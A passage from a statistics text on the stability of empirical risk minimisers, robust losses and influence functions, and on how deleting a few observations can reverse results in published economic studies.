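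Bousquet and Elisseeff acknowledge that a rule that is stable in their sense has to depart significantly from the empirical risk minimiser and tolerate more training errors. Even then, it cannot be usefully stable if classifiers are scored only as right or wrong. The loss is always 0 or 1, so the stability parameter β is either 1, which guarantees nothing, or 0, which means that the rule returns the same classifier whatever the data. Their results for classification therefore use a smoothed loss on a real-valued score.

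### Candidates that nearly tie

Uniform stability must hold for every possible sample, including implausible ones. An analyst who wants to use an unpenalised minimiser can instead require stability only for most samples drawn from the population.

Caponnetto and Rakhlin (2006), in *Stability Properties of Empirical Risk Minimization over Donsker Classes*, show that the diameter of the set of near-minimisers of the empirical risk shrinks to zero in probability as the sample size n grows, if the tolerance that defines the set shrinks faster than 1/√n. The distance between two candidates is the standard deviation of the difference between their losses, so two sets of coefficients that always produce the same losses count as a single point. The set shrinks even if the population risk has several minimisers that are far apart. The result applies to Donsker classes, which are families where the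 central limit theorem holds for all candidates at once, such as families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of capacity).

Two functions can have the same population risk but do well on different observations. The difference between their average losses on the sample is then random, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. If the tolerance is much smaller than that, both functions fall within it only by coincidence. Caponnetto and Rakhlin use such a pair to show that the condition cannot be relaxed, because with a tolerance of order 1/√n both functions remain near-minimisers with a probability that does not vanish as n grows.

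Stability then follows from the 2D bound of the previous section. If losses lie between 0 and 1, changing M observations shifts each candidate's average loss by at most about M/n, so the new minimiser's average loss on the original data is within about 2M/n of the old minimum. When M grows more slowly than √n, 2M/n shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the new minimiser is close to the old one with probability approaching 1. This holds even if someone chooses the M observations to do as much damage as possible.

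The theorem describes a limit and guarantees little at any particular sample size. The paper also proves an explicit rate for some classes, but it is extremely slow. For a class of moderate complexity (V = 10 in the paper's notation), with the theorem's other exponents at one half, a million times as much data shrinks the guaranteed diameter by only about a tenth.

### How fast the jumps become rare

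For a finite set of classifiers scored by their errors, Kutin and Niyogi showed in 2002 that if one classifier is strictly the best in the population, the probability that replacing one observation changes the fitted classifier's losses falls exponentially with the sample size. They conjectured that when two or more tie for best, the probability cannot fall faster than 1/√n. In *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Rubinstein and Simma (2010) proved this conjecture and showed that the probability does fall at that rate.

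The proof tracks the difference between the error counts of two classifiers with the same expected error. Only the observations on which the two disagree matter, and each of them raises or lowers the difference by one with equal probability. Replacing an observation can change the winner only if the other observations leave the two counts within one of each other. If the classifiers disagree on k of those other observations, the probability of this is of order 1/√k.

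This is compatible with Caponnetto and Rakhlin's proof that the chance of a jump goes to zero. Rubinstein and Simma prove that a tie makes this convergence slow. Neither result shows that two separate samples will lead to the same classifier.

### Two equally good classifiers

Suppose classifiers A and B have the same error rate in the population but disagree on 20% of inputs, and an analyst picks the one with fewer errors on 10,000 observations. The classifiers disagree on about 2,000 of these, and exactly one is wrong each time. The difference between their error counts has mean zero and a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45.

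The two counts are within one of each other in about 2.7% of samples. Even in those samples, replacing a random observation usually has no effect, because A and B agree on most observations. Across all samples, a random replacement changes the winner about 0.3% of the time.

Drawing a fresh sample amounts to tossing the coins again. About half the time, the minimiser is then the other classifier, and more data does not help because there is no better classifier.

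Someone who wants to reverse the choice can usually do so by deleting 1% of the sample. If A leads, that person deletes 100 observations that only B gets wrong, which makes B the winner whenever A's lead was less than 100. This works in about 97% of samples, because 100 is more than two standard deviations of the lead.

| Change to the data | Winner changes, n = 10,000 | Winner changes, n = 1,000,000 |
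|---|---|---|
| Replace one random observation | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Delete the worst 10 observations | 17% | 1.7% |
| Delete the worst 1% | 97% | almost always |
| Draw a fresh sample | 50% | 50% |

Caponnetto and Rakhlin's theorem implies that deleting a fixed number of points becomes harmless as the sample grows. Deleting a fixed percentage, such as 1%, becomes more damaging, because the number of deleted points grows in proportion to n while the typical lead grows only like √n.

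Picking the winner also lowers the error count by about 18 on average, so the winner's training error rate is 0.18 percentage points too low. The replace-one identity gives the same figure, because in 0.18% of replacements the new observation switches the choice to the classifier that classifies it correctly, which cuts the loss on that observation from 1 to 0. This optimism shrinks like 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n rate in the smooth problems.

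If B's error rate were two percentage points higher than A's, A would make 200 fewer errors on average, and near-ties would be roughly 20,000 times rarer than with equal error rates. With a gap of half a point, A would make only 50 fewer errors on average, barely more than one standard deviation, and near-ties would still be about half as common as with equal rates. The exponential rate for a unique best classifier is therefore little help until the sample is large enough to tell the best from the second best.

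### How many different answers there can be

*On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations* (Chatterjee and Ray, 2024) shows that, in a range of problems, small changes in the data do not each produce a substantially different answer, even though many candidates may nearly tie. Its leading example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest closed tour through n points, here scattered at random. Replacing each point in turn with a new random point, and solving the problem again each time, gives n optimal tours. The number of substantially different tours among them stays bounded as n grows. More exactly, for any small ε there is a number K, independent of n, such that with high probability all but a fraction ε of the tours lie within ε of one of K tours. The distance between two tours is the number of links that appear in only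 one of them, divided by n.

The proof again concerns near-minimisers. Replacing one of n points in a unit square typically changes the length of the shortest tour by order 1/√n. Chatterjee and Ray show that the tours within this margin of the shortest fall into a bounded number of clusters, and that most of the new shortest tours are in or very near these clusters.

Chatterjee had proved that one of the problems they cover, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of disordered magnets, is "chaotic". It has many very different solutions whose values come within a vanishing fraction of the optimum. This is compatible with their result, because even a vanishing fraction of the optimum can be far larger than the effect of a single input.

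The theorem is weaker than the word "stable" suggests, because it allows the answer to jump between distant solutions as long as their number stays bounded. The choice between classifiers A and B counts as stable in this sense, since there are only two possible answers.

### Curvature and regret

A jump to a different answer does harm only if the new answer is worse. Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, measure this harm as regret, the value a decision-maker loses on average by acting on an estimate instead of the truth. Their decision-maker picks a point w from a convex set to maximise w · μ. The mean μ is unknown, so she uses the sample average in its place.

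If several decisions are optimal at a given mean, the worst regret over all true means within a distance of order 1/√n of it is of order 1/√n. If the optimal decision is unique and the boundary of the set curves smoothly around it, the worst regret is of order 1/n. For normal data, the leading term in the smooth case is tr(ΣH)/(2n), where Σ is the covariance of the data and H here is the Hessian of the best achievable value as a function of μ. This H is large where the boundary is flat, so it acts as an inverse curvature, and the formula has the same form as tr(H⁻¹J)/(2n).

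The curvature can reduce average regret considerably. Suppose a decision-maker uses 10,000 observations to choose between two options. The true difference between them is 0.01, and she estimates it with a standard error of 0.01. She picks the worse option 16% of the time and loses 0.01 when she does, so her average regret is 0.0016. Now suppose she uses 10,000 observations to choose a point in a disc of radius 1, where the true mean has length 1 and each coordinate of the data has variance 1. Her choice misses the best direction by a small angle, and she loses half the square of that angle. Her average regret is 1/20,000, or 0.00005.

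A unique optimum does not by itself guarantee regret of order 1/n. Yang and Yuan give cases where the value has no quadratic term in the relevant directions and the attainable regret is of order 1/n². Here, rare extreme observations can dominate the average. When the data have Laplace tails, which are heavier than normal ones, and the value grows like a fourth power, the plain sample average has regret of order 1/n for some nearby distributions. Truncating extreme values before averaging restores the 1/n² rate.

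### Stable losses and stable parameters

Most of these guarantees concern losses. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical Learning*, show that stability of the loss is enough for prediction. They remove one observation, refit the model, and compare the loss on that observation before and after. For bounded losses, they prove that empirical risk minimisation is consistent if and only if this difference tends to zero. Consistency means that the fitted model's risk approaches the lowest that any candidate can achieve, whatever the population. Their condition does not require the parameters to converge.

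In the example of the lender's misdirected letter, one household moved two coefficients by 250 each, yet almost nobody's prediction changed. A milder version of this occurs in ordinary problems. In a direction with curvature h and gradient variance j, the typical error of the minimiser is √(j/n)/h, which adds j/(2nh) to the population risk. If the model is correct and the loss is a negative log-likelihood, j equals h, so the increase is 1/(2n) whatever the curvature. With 500 observations, the typical error is 0.014 where the curvature is 10 and 0.14 where it is 0.1, but each direction adds 0.001 to the risk. The lower curvature therefore makes the parameter estimate ten times less accurate without making the predictions worse.

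Stable parameters do not guarantee stable losses for individuals. When a bank that accepts applicants above a cut-off score refits its model, an applicant who was just above the cut-off can go from accepted to refused even if no coefficient changes before the third decimal place.

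## Losses that resist bad observations

The results on random sampling assume that every observation comes from the population under study. Real data also contain gross errors, such as a slipped decimal point or a reading in the wrong units. Zhang, Xu and Sun (2024), in *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation*, cite an estimate by the statistician Frank Hampel and colleagues that gross errors commonly make up 1 to 10 per cent of routine data, though high-quality data may have none. A single gross error can move a least-squares estimate by any amount, just as the household with a profit of six million moved the lender's estimate. The classical remedy is to minimise a different loss.

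### Five numbers and a typing error

To summarise a list of numbers by a single value θ, an analyst can minimise the average squared error (x − θ)², which gives the mean, or the average absolute error |x − θ|, which gives the median. The Huber loss compromises between the two. It equals half the squared error for errors up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. With a threshold of 1, the loss for an error r is r²/2 if |r| ≤ 1 and |r| − ½ otherwise.

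Suppose the sample is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and someone types 50 in place of the 5.

| | Squared | Absolute | Huber, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the correct data | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimate with the error | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum from the correct data | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Minimum with the error | 362 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

At the minimiser, the slopes of the five losses sum to zero. The slope of the squared loss is proportional to the observation's distance from θ, so at θ = 3 the slope for 50 is 23.5 times as large as the slope for 5. Under absolute loss, the slope has the same size however far away the observation is. Under Huber loss, its size grows with distance up to the threshold, here 1, and then stays constant. Both 5 and 50 are more than 1 above 3, so the slopes still sum to zero at θ = 3 when 50 replaces 5.

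Under both resistant losses the minimiser hardly moves, but the minimum rises more than eightfold. This is the opposite of the earlier examples, where the minimiser moved a long way while the minimum hardly changed.

### Influence, sensitivity and breakdown

Hampel's influence function describes how an estimate responds to a little extra probability at one point. It treats the estimator as a function T whose input is a whole distribution F. Write δ_z for the distribution that puts all its probability at z, and mix a small share ε of it into F:

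IF(z) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) − T(F)] / ε

This is a functional derivative, a derivative with respect to a distribution instead of a number. The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ + εz, where μ is the mean of F, so the influence function of the mean is z − μ. If an estimator minimises an average loss of x − θ, its influence function is the loss's slope at z − θ divided by the average curvature. This is the inverse-Hessian formula for a single parameter. Broderick and colleagues show that a sample's influence scores are the values of the influence function at the observed points, up to a factor of n that depends on how one counts the weights. The function is also defined at values not yet observed.

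Zhang and colleagues use the influence function to approximate the shift caused by one outlier in a sample of n, which is about IF(z)/n. For example, all three losses can give an estimate of 2.5 for the sample 1, 2, 3, 4. If 50 is added, its influence on the mean is 47.5, and dividing by 5 gives a shift of 9.5, which matches the new mean of 12 exactly. For the Huber estimate, two of the four original values lie within 1 of 2.5, so the average curvature of the loss is ½. The slope at 50 is 1, so the influence is 2. Dividing by 5 gives a shift of 0.4 and a predicted estimate of 2.9, compared with the true value of 3.

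Two numbers summarise an estimator's sensitivity to bad data. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all possible z. It measures the most that a very small amount of contamination can move the estimate, per unit of contamination. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the sample whose replacement with arbitrary values can move the estimate without limit. For the five numbers, corrupting one breaks the mean, but corrupting both 4 and 5 leaves the median and the Huber estimate at 3. Breaking either of them takes three bad values. As the sample grows, the breakdown point approaches 0 for the mean and one half for the median and the Huber estimate.

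For a normal population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the three losses compare as follows.

| | Squared | Absolute | Huber, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of a value z | z | 1.25 above 0, −1.25 below | 1.46z, limited to between −1.46 and 1.46 |
| Gross-error sensitivity | unlimited | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Breakdown point, large samples | 0 | ½ | ½ |

If 1% of the data are bad, the median therefore moves by at most about 0.0125 standard deviations, wherever the bad values lie.

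These figures apply to estimating a single centre. In a regression, an observation's influence is also proportional to its predictor, and limiting the slope of the loss does not change that. Suppose five points lie exactly on the line y = x, at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and someone types 500 for the last x. The slope of the best line through the origin falls from 1 to about 0.01 under all three losses, because each fits the misrecorded point almost perfectly and the others badly. Zhang and colleagues, citing a textbook by Huber and Ronchetti, write that estimators based on the Huber or absolute loss are not robust to outliers. This is correct for outlying predictors but too broad, because these losses work well against outlying responses. The lender's predictor can only be 0 or 1, so a correctly coded file would not have this problem.

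### Squared influence and the standard error

The influence function also gives the ordinary sampling error. To first order, the error of an estimate is the average of the n observations' influences:

T(sample) − T(F) ≈ [IF(x₁) + … + IF(xₙ)] / n

Influences have mean zero over the population, so for independent observations the variance of this average is E[IF(x)²]/n. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the estimate from a large sample is approximately normal with that variance.

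With several parameters, the influence of an observation is −H⁻¹g, where g is its gradient. Averaging the products of these influences gives a covariance matrix of

H⁻¹JH⁻¹ / n

where J is the covariance of the gradients, as in the formula for optimism. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula, because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. In the lender's trial, a treated household whose profit is r above its group's average has an influence of 2r on β₁, and a control household has −2r. With a standard deviation of 100, the mean squared influence is 40,000. Dividing by 12,000 and taking the square root gives the standard error of 1.8.

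A few observations with very large influence can dominate an estimate's variance, so limiting their influence can make the estimate more precise. But for normal data, the mean is already as precise as possible, and limiting the influence of distant observations discards information. The Huber estimate with threshold 1 then has 1.11 times the variance of the mean, and the median has 1.57 times, so an analyst who uses the median needs 57% more observations to match the mean's precision.

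If 5% of the observations come from a normal distribution with the same centre but ten times the standard deviation, the figure for the mean rises to 5.95, compared with 1.26 for Huber and 1.72 for the median. The Huber loss is appealing because it is a tenth less precise than the mean on clean data but nearly five times as precise on contaminated data.

### The resistant estimate may have a different target

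A loss that resists bad observations can change the estimator's target as well as reduce its precision. Zhang and colleagues note that the population minimiser of squared loss is the mean of the outcome for given inputs, while that of a quantile loss is a quantile, such as the median. Switching from squared loss to a quantile loss therefore changes the target when the mean and the quantile differ.

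The exponential distribution with mean 1 shows how far the median can be from the mean. The distribution is skewed, with many small values and a few large ones that raise the mean. Half its probability lies below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so the sample median approaches 0.693 as the sample grows. With 10,000 observations, the standard error of the median is 0.01, so the true mean is about 31 standard errors away. A confidence interval for the median would be narrow, but anyone who mistook it for an interval for the mean would be badly wrong.

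The Huber threshold sets the exchange rate between resistance and target.

| Threshold | Limit of the estimate | Gross-error sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (median) | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 3.06 |
| infinite (mean) | 1 | unlimited |

An analyst can raise the threshold as the sample grows so that the estimate tends to the mean, but this weakens the protection against a single bad record. The trade-off is unavoidable because the loss treats a few very large values the same way whether they are errors or real data that make the mean as high as it is.

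The difference matters whenever the target is a total or a mean. An insurer that expects 1,000 claims with this distribution will pay out about 1,000. If it sets its premiums by the median claim, it will collect only 693, because the median gives little weight to large claims that are genuine and must be paid. The same problem arises with a public programme's total cost, a country's emissions and the lender's overall return.

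Even then, the resistant estimate may have the smaller error. If 1% of the insurer's records are a hundred times too large, the recorded mean tends to 1.99, which is 0.99 above the true mean, while the median tends to 0.703, which is 0.30 below it. Checking the largest records against the original claims would be better than using either estimate, since it removes errors without discarding real claims.

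If the errors are symmetric around the centre, the mean, the median and the Huber estimate all have the same target, and the choice of loss affects only precision and resistance. Comparisons between groups don't need symmetry if the effect is the same for everyone. If the loan raises every household's profit by 4, the difference in medians is 4 whatever the shape of the distribution, because the skew affects both groups equally and cancels. But if profits are exponential with a mean of 100 without the loan, and the loan raises each by 4%, the difference in means is still 4 while the difference in medians is only 2.8. The median would suit a lender interested in the typical household, but not one interested in the programme's total benefit.

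### Kernel methods with contaminated data

Theorists have asked the same questions about kernel methods, which fit flexible functions by adding up similarity functions centred on the training inputs. A norm measures the fitted function's complexity, and the analyst usually adds a penalty of λ times the squared norm.

Guo, Xu and Zhang (2020), in *Statistical Robustness of Empirical Risks in Machine Learning*, prove that the lowest achievable expected loss changes continuously with the distribution of the data. They assume that the loss is continuous and bounded above by a function of the data that is the same for every candidate, that the kernel varies continuously, and that the candidates' norms have a common bound. The loss need not be convex and there may be many minimisers, because the proof uses the fact that the minimum cannot move by more than the largest change in any candidate's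 expected loss.

For this theorem, two distributions are close only if they put similar probability in similar places and the bounding function has a similar average under both. For squared loss and linear functions, the bounding function grows with the square of the profit. The clerk's record of 6,000,000 makes up only about 1 in 12,000 records, but it raises the average squared profit by three billion. Guo and colleagues can therefore guarantee stability under mild contamination, such as small measurement errors or a modest shift in the population, but not under gross errors of unlimited size. If all possible data lie within a bounded region, the condition on averages holds automatically.

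Zhang and colleagues study the fitted function, which they argue may matter more to users than the minimum. They compare the distributions of fits across clean and contaminated samples, and show that for large samples these distributions are close if the underlying populations are close. This result requires more assumptions: the loss must be convex, a slightly higher moment of the bounding function must be bounded, and either the penalty λ must stay above some positive number or the unpenalised population problem must have a unique solution. Without the last condition, the fit could jump between distant candidates that do equally well, as it did between the two classifiers.

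Zhang and colleagues also bound the size of the effect for convex losses whose slope changes at a limited rate, which include the squared and Huber losses but not the absolute loss. Under further conditions on the data and kernel, the distance between the two distributions of fits is at most a constant times the distance between the populations, and in their proof the constant is proportional to 1/λ. The distance between populations is how far, on average, probability has to be moved to turn one into the other. Moving one household in 12,000 by six million gives a distance of 500, or five standard deviations of profit, so the bound allows a single bad record to have a large effect.

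These theorems assume that the contaminated observations are independent draws from one distribution, which doesn't fit an otherwise good file with one or two corrupted records. For that case, Zhang and colleagues return to the influence function and give conditions under which it is finite at each point. It can still grow without limit as the point moves away from the rest of the data. Bounding it by the same limit at every point requires a further regularity condition and a bounded gradient. The gradient is bounded for logistic loss with a Gaussian kernel, but not for squared loss if the outcomes can be arbitrarily large.

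The minimum is stable under weaker conditions than the minimiser when the whole distribution shifts slightly, but the minimiser is more robust to an outlier when the loss is resistant. By the envelope theorem, the influence of a point z on the minimum is the loss at z minus the old minimum. Under both absolute and Huber loss, this grows without limit as z moves away from the rest of the data. In the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, the minimum absolute loss is 1 and the loss at 50 is 47.5, so adding 50 should raise the minimum by about 46.5/5, to 10.3. The actual new minimum is 10.2.

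### Deleting ordinary observations

A resistant loss limits the influence of each observation, but an analyst who deletes observations can choose many that shift the estimate in the same direction. Broderick and colleagues add that the gross-error test and the deletion test define failure differently. An estimator fails the gross-error test if contamination can change it without limit, and the deletion test if the change is large enough to reverse the conclusion. A bounded influence function therefore gives little protection when the conclusion rests on a small margin.

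Suppose the lender compares medians instead of means. With bell-shaped profits, the medians are also 104 and 100. A clerk would have to corrupt about 3,000 treated households to move the difference without limit, but an analyst could bring it to zero by deleting 192 treated households with profits above 104, or 1.6% of the sample. Any 192 of them will do, since a household that earns 105 affects the median as much as one that earns 400. With means, deleting fewer than 90 well-chosen households is enough. The median therefore requires about twice as many deletions, which is a modest gain for an estimator with the highest possible breakdown point.

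The median can even be more fragile than the mean. Its gross-error sensitivity is 1/(2f), where f is the population's density at the median, so it is large where observations are sparse. Suppose that 51 households earn nothing and 50 earn 200. The median is 0. Deleting two of the households that earn nothing raises it to 200, while the mean only rises from 99 to 101. The Huber estimate with threshold 1 jumps from about 1 to about 199. Every record is correct and none is unusual. The median and Huber objectives are nearly flat between the two groups, so deleting two households moves their minimum from one group to the other.

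Removing outliers before the analysis has the same limitation. In a 2009 study of Progresa, a Mexican cash transfer programme, Angelucci and De Giorgi measured consumption among poor households that qualified for the money and better-off neighbours who did not. They trimmed the largest consumption values for the neighbours because they were concerned about the influence of those values. When Broderick and colleagues tested the results by deleting observations, the estimates for the poor households were quite robust, but those for the neighbours were much more sensitive despite the trimming.

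## Re-analysing published studies with a few observations removed

To find the most influential set exactly, an analyst would have to refit the model once for each possible small group of observations, leaving that group out. A sample of 400 has about a billion groups of four, so at one second per refit the search would take about 33 years. Broderick and two colleagues developed a shortcut, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP), and used it to re-analyse several prominent economic studies. *15 new articles on statistical workflow* (2026) lists a two-part journal version by the same three researchers. The journal is *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, according to *Statistical Workflow* by Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath, which appears in the same issue.

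### From weights to a refit

Each observation has a weight of 1 in the original analysis and 0 after deletion. The analyst computes each observation's influence score from the inverse-Hessian formula, without refitting the model. For a simple regression on 16,500 households, this takes a fraction of a second.

Next, the analyst uses the scores to select the observations, up to 1% of the sample for example, whose deletion should push the estimate furthest towards the opposite conclusion. The sum of their scores is the predicted change in the estimate. The analyst then deletes these observations and reruns the original analysis. If the conclusion reverses, it depended on those observations, even if the approximation used to select them was crude. If it doesn't reverse, deleting a different group might still reverse it.

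The method can test whether removing a few observations changes the sign of an effect or its statistical significance. A stricter test is whether the removal produces a significant effect of the opposite sign. The method works for any estimator that solves a smooth set of equations, including least squares, maximum likelihood and instrumental variables. Researchers have since applied it to rankings of language models.

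### Signal, noise and shape

Suppose the estimate is positive, and let ψᵢ be the influence score of observation i. Deleting a group of observations lowers the estimate by approximately the sum of their scores. Broderick and colleagues write this sum as the product of two factors.

The noise is the root mean square of nψᵢ over the sample. By the sandwich formula, it equals the standard error times √n, so it settles at a constant as the sample grows. Dividing each nψᵢ by the noise gives standardised scores with mean 0 and mean square 1. The shape is the sum of the largest standardised scores, up to a fraction α of the sample, divided by n. Multiplying the two back together gives

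largest predicted fall = noise × shape

The signal is the change that would overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion is that the effect is positive, the signal is the estimate itself. The conclusion is therefore fragile when

signal / noise ≤ shape

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the largest 1% average about 2.66, so the shape at 1% removal is 0.01 × 2.66 = 0.0266. For any distribution, the shape is at most √(α(1 − α)), where α is the fraction removed, which gives 0.0995 at 1%. If the deleted scores average m, the remaining ones average −αm/(1 − α), because all the scores sum to zero. The mean square of the whole sample is therefore at least αm²/(1 − α). Since the mean square is 1, m is at most √((1 − α)/α), so the shape, αm, is at most √(α(1 − α)). The shape reaches this limit when the deleted scores all share one value and the remaining scores all share another.

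Heavy tails make the shape smaller. In data simulated from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values, Broderick and colleagues found a shape of only 0.0022. Outliers still make an estimate more fragile overall because they increase the noise.

In the lender's trial, the signal is 4 and the noise is 200 (the square root of the mean squared influence, 40,000), so the ratio is 0.02. Deleting the worst 1% of households lowers the estimate by about 0.0266 noise units, which is more than 0.02, so the sign reversed. The t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, equals the same ratio times √n. With 10,000 households, an effect of 0.02 noise units has a t-statistic of 2, which is barely significant. With a million households, the t-statistic is 20, and the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet in both samples, deleting the worst 1% lowers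 the estimate to about −0.0066 noise units.

A reader can turn this around and divide a published t-statistic by √n to get a first idea of how fragile a result is.

A finding of "no significant effect" is even easier to overturn by removing a few observations. Making such an estimate significant requires moving it no more than 1.96/√n noise units, a distance that shrinks as the sample grows. With normal scores, deleting 1% of the observations is enough once the sample has more than about 5,400. For any fixed percentage, every null result can be overturned this way once the sample is large enough.

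### One household in Mexico

Broderick and colleagues re-analysed a trial of small loans in Mexico by Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, published in 2015, which covered about 16,500 households. They regressed household business profit on whether the household had access to the loans, the same regression as the lender's. They estimated that access lowered profit by 4.55 dollars per fortnight (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88.

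Deleting one household changed the estimate to +0.40 and reduced the standard error to 3.19. The household's influence score was 4.95, or 24.5 when squared. The squared standard error before the deletion was 34.6, so this household accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance.

The original study reported no significant effect, so a change of sign does not contradict it. Other deletions are more troubling because they make the effect significant, in either direction. Removing 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, changes the estimate to +7.03 (standard error 2.55), a clearly significant gain. Removing 14 households chosen to produce a significant loss changes it to −10.96 (standard error 5.57), which is just significant. An analyst with some discretion over which records to exclude could have published either result.

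Broderick and colleagues also re-analysed six similar trials in other countries. In all seven trials, deleting less than 1% of the sample changed the sign or the significance of the effect on profit. In Ethiopia, as in Mexico, deleting one household reversed the sign. In Bosnia and India, deleting one household made an insignificant gain significant. The trial in Mongolia was the smallest, but its sign was among the hardest to reverse, requiring the deletion of 16 households, or 1.7% of the sample.

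A more elaborate model was also sensitive to a few observations. Meager's Bayesian model pools all seven trials and allows for the extreme profits of a few households. Its estimate of the loans' effect on positive profits was 0.078, with a standard deviation of 0.033, and deleting 74 of some 35,000 households made it negative. The same model also produced AMIP's worst failure, on a parameter that measures how much the effect on losses varies between countries. AMIP selected 177 households whose deletion should have lowered the logarithm of this parameter from −2.3 to −4.1, but refitting the model without them raised it to −0.15. An analyst who skipped the refit would have reported a large change in the wrong direction. The approximation failed because the parameter cannot be negative and was already close to zero, where a linear approximation is unreliable.

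### Medicaid and cash transfers

Many of the microcredit estimates were insignificant before any observations were removed, so a study with precise results is a better test. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed winners and losers a year later. The data include 23,741 respondents and seven measures of health. Winning improved all seven, mostly with p-values well below 0.01.

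For most of these measures, deleting about 0.5% of the respondents reversed the sign of the estimated effect, and deleting less than 1% produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The most robust result was for whether people rated their health as at least good, where the sign changed after 1.2% were deleted. Deleting only 11 respondents was enough to remove the significance of the least robust result, which was for the number of days on which poor health did not impair normal activities.

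The table sets the last survey round of the Progresa cash-transfer study beside some of the other findings.

| Result | Estimate (standard error) | Deletions to reverse the sign | Deletions for a significant opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, profit | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Philippines, profit | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 (0.81%) | 58 (5.21%) |
| Oregon, health not poor | 0.029 (0.005) | 156 (0.67%) | 224 (0.96%) |
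| Oregon, unimpaired days | 0.381 (0.162) | 74 (0.34%) | 147 (0.67%) |
| Progresa, poor households | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) | 986 (9.37%) |
| Progresa, ineligible neighbours | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | not reached with 92 (2.16%) |

The effect on poor households is robust. In the previous survey round, too, reversing its sign required removing 3.6% of the sample. Removing three observations made the effect on their neighbours statistically insignificant in both rounds.

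The Philippine trial found no significant effects, but making it show a significant loss requires removing a much larger share of the data than reversing most of the Oregon results does, mainly because its sample is smaller. With about 1,100 households, an estimate has to be 0.059 noise units from zero to count as significant, compared with 0.013 in the Oregon survey.

The Oregon results also show the limits of the 0.0266 figure. For the "health not poor" measure, the signal is roughly 0.036 noise units, so with normal scores the result would have survived the deletion of 1% of observations, but it reversed after the deletion of 0.67%. This is probably because the answer is either yes or no. Relatively few people report poor health, and those who do have similar, large influence scores, which brings the shape closer to its upper limit.

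### Observations that hide one another

AMIP's errors have tended to run in one direction, towards missing fragility that exists. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for linear regression that makes the reason clear. Let K be the matrix of predictors for the observations that the analyst keeps, D the matrix for those she deletes, and r the deleted observations' residuals in the original fit. The original coefficients θ̂ and the refitted coefficients θ̃ satisfy

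KᵀKθ̂ = Kᵀy + Dᵀr

KᵀKθ̃ = Kᵀy

where y contains the outcomes of the observations she keeps. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

θ̂ − θ̃ = (KᵀK)⁻¹Dᵀr

The sum of influence scores differs from the exact formula only in using the predictors of the whole sample rather than those of the remaining observations. This made little difference in the lender's trial (4.00 versus 4.08), but it matters a great deal if the deleted observations have extreme predictor values.

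Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, constructed an example in which the influence score greatly understates the effect of removing one point. The data are 1,000 ordinary points scattered around a line with slope −1, plus a single point at x = y = 1,000,000, which moves the fitted slope to almost +1. In a simplified version without an intercept, that point's residual is only about 0.002. The sum of squared predictors is about 10¹² with the point and 1,000 without it. The influence score is therefore 1,000,000 × 0.002/10¹², or two billionths, while deleting the point actually changes the slope by 1,000,000 × 0.002/1,000, or 2. In the version with an intercept, which Huang and colleagues ran, AMIP chose to delete one of the ordinary points, so refitting the model without the chosen point did not reveal the problem either.

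Refitting exactly with each point deleted in turn solves this case, but it fails if there is a second point next to the first, a problem statisticians call masking. Deleting either point changes the slope by about a billionth because the other keeps the line in place, but deleting both changes it by 2.

A greedy search can overcome masking by deleting observations one at a time. It calculates exactly how much removing each observation would change the estimate, deletes the one with the largest effect, refits, and repeats. Deleting the first outlier reveals the influence of the second. The method comes from older work on outliers, and Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed it for this problem in 2021.

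Huang and colleagues compared the available methods on six datasets, three simulated and three real, in which deleting at most 1% of the observations reverses the sign of a slope. In the second simulation, ten of 1,010 points form a distant cluster that reverses the overall trend, and in the third the other points have so little spread in x that they barely determine a slope. The real datasets cover gene activity in mouse cells, house prices in Ames, Iowa, and measurements of saltmarsh sparrows. NetApprox, in the last column, is an optimisation method by Moitra and Rohatgi.

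| Dataset | AMIP | Exact single deletions, added up | Greedy search, exact deletions | NetApprox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant point | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Distant cluster | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Little spread in x | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Mouse genes | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| House prices | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Sparrows | passes | passes | passes | fails |

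Only the greedy search with exact deletions passed every test. A greedy version of AMIP failed on the single distant point. One version of a program by Freund and Hopkins failed on five of the datasets, and another failed on two. In the mouse data, AMIP found no reversal when allowed to delete up to 656 of the 65,539 observations, while the greedy search found one by deleting 172.

The greedy search is slower than AMIP but still practical. On 75,000 simulated observations with 50 predictors, it took 76 seconds on a laptop-class processor, while AMIP took 0.03 seconds and NetApprox took an hour.

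The six datasets were chosen to expose failures, so they don't show how often AMIP fails in practice. Huang and colleagues also describe real analyses in which every method succeeds. They used only part of the house-price and sparrow data so that a handful of observations would make up about 1% of the data, although they report that AMIP also fails on the full house-price data, where the percentage is smaller. Greedy search also fails on some data constructed to defeat it. All the tests concern the sign of a coefficient in linear regression, so they provide little evidence about significance or more complex models.

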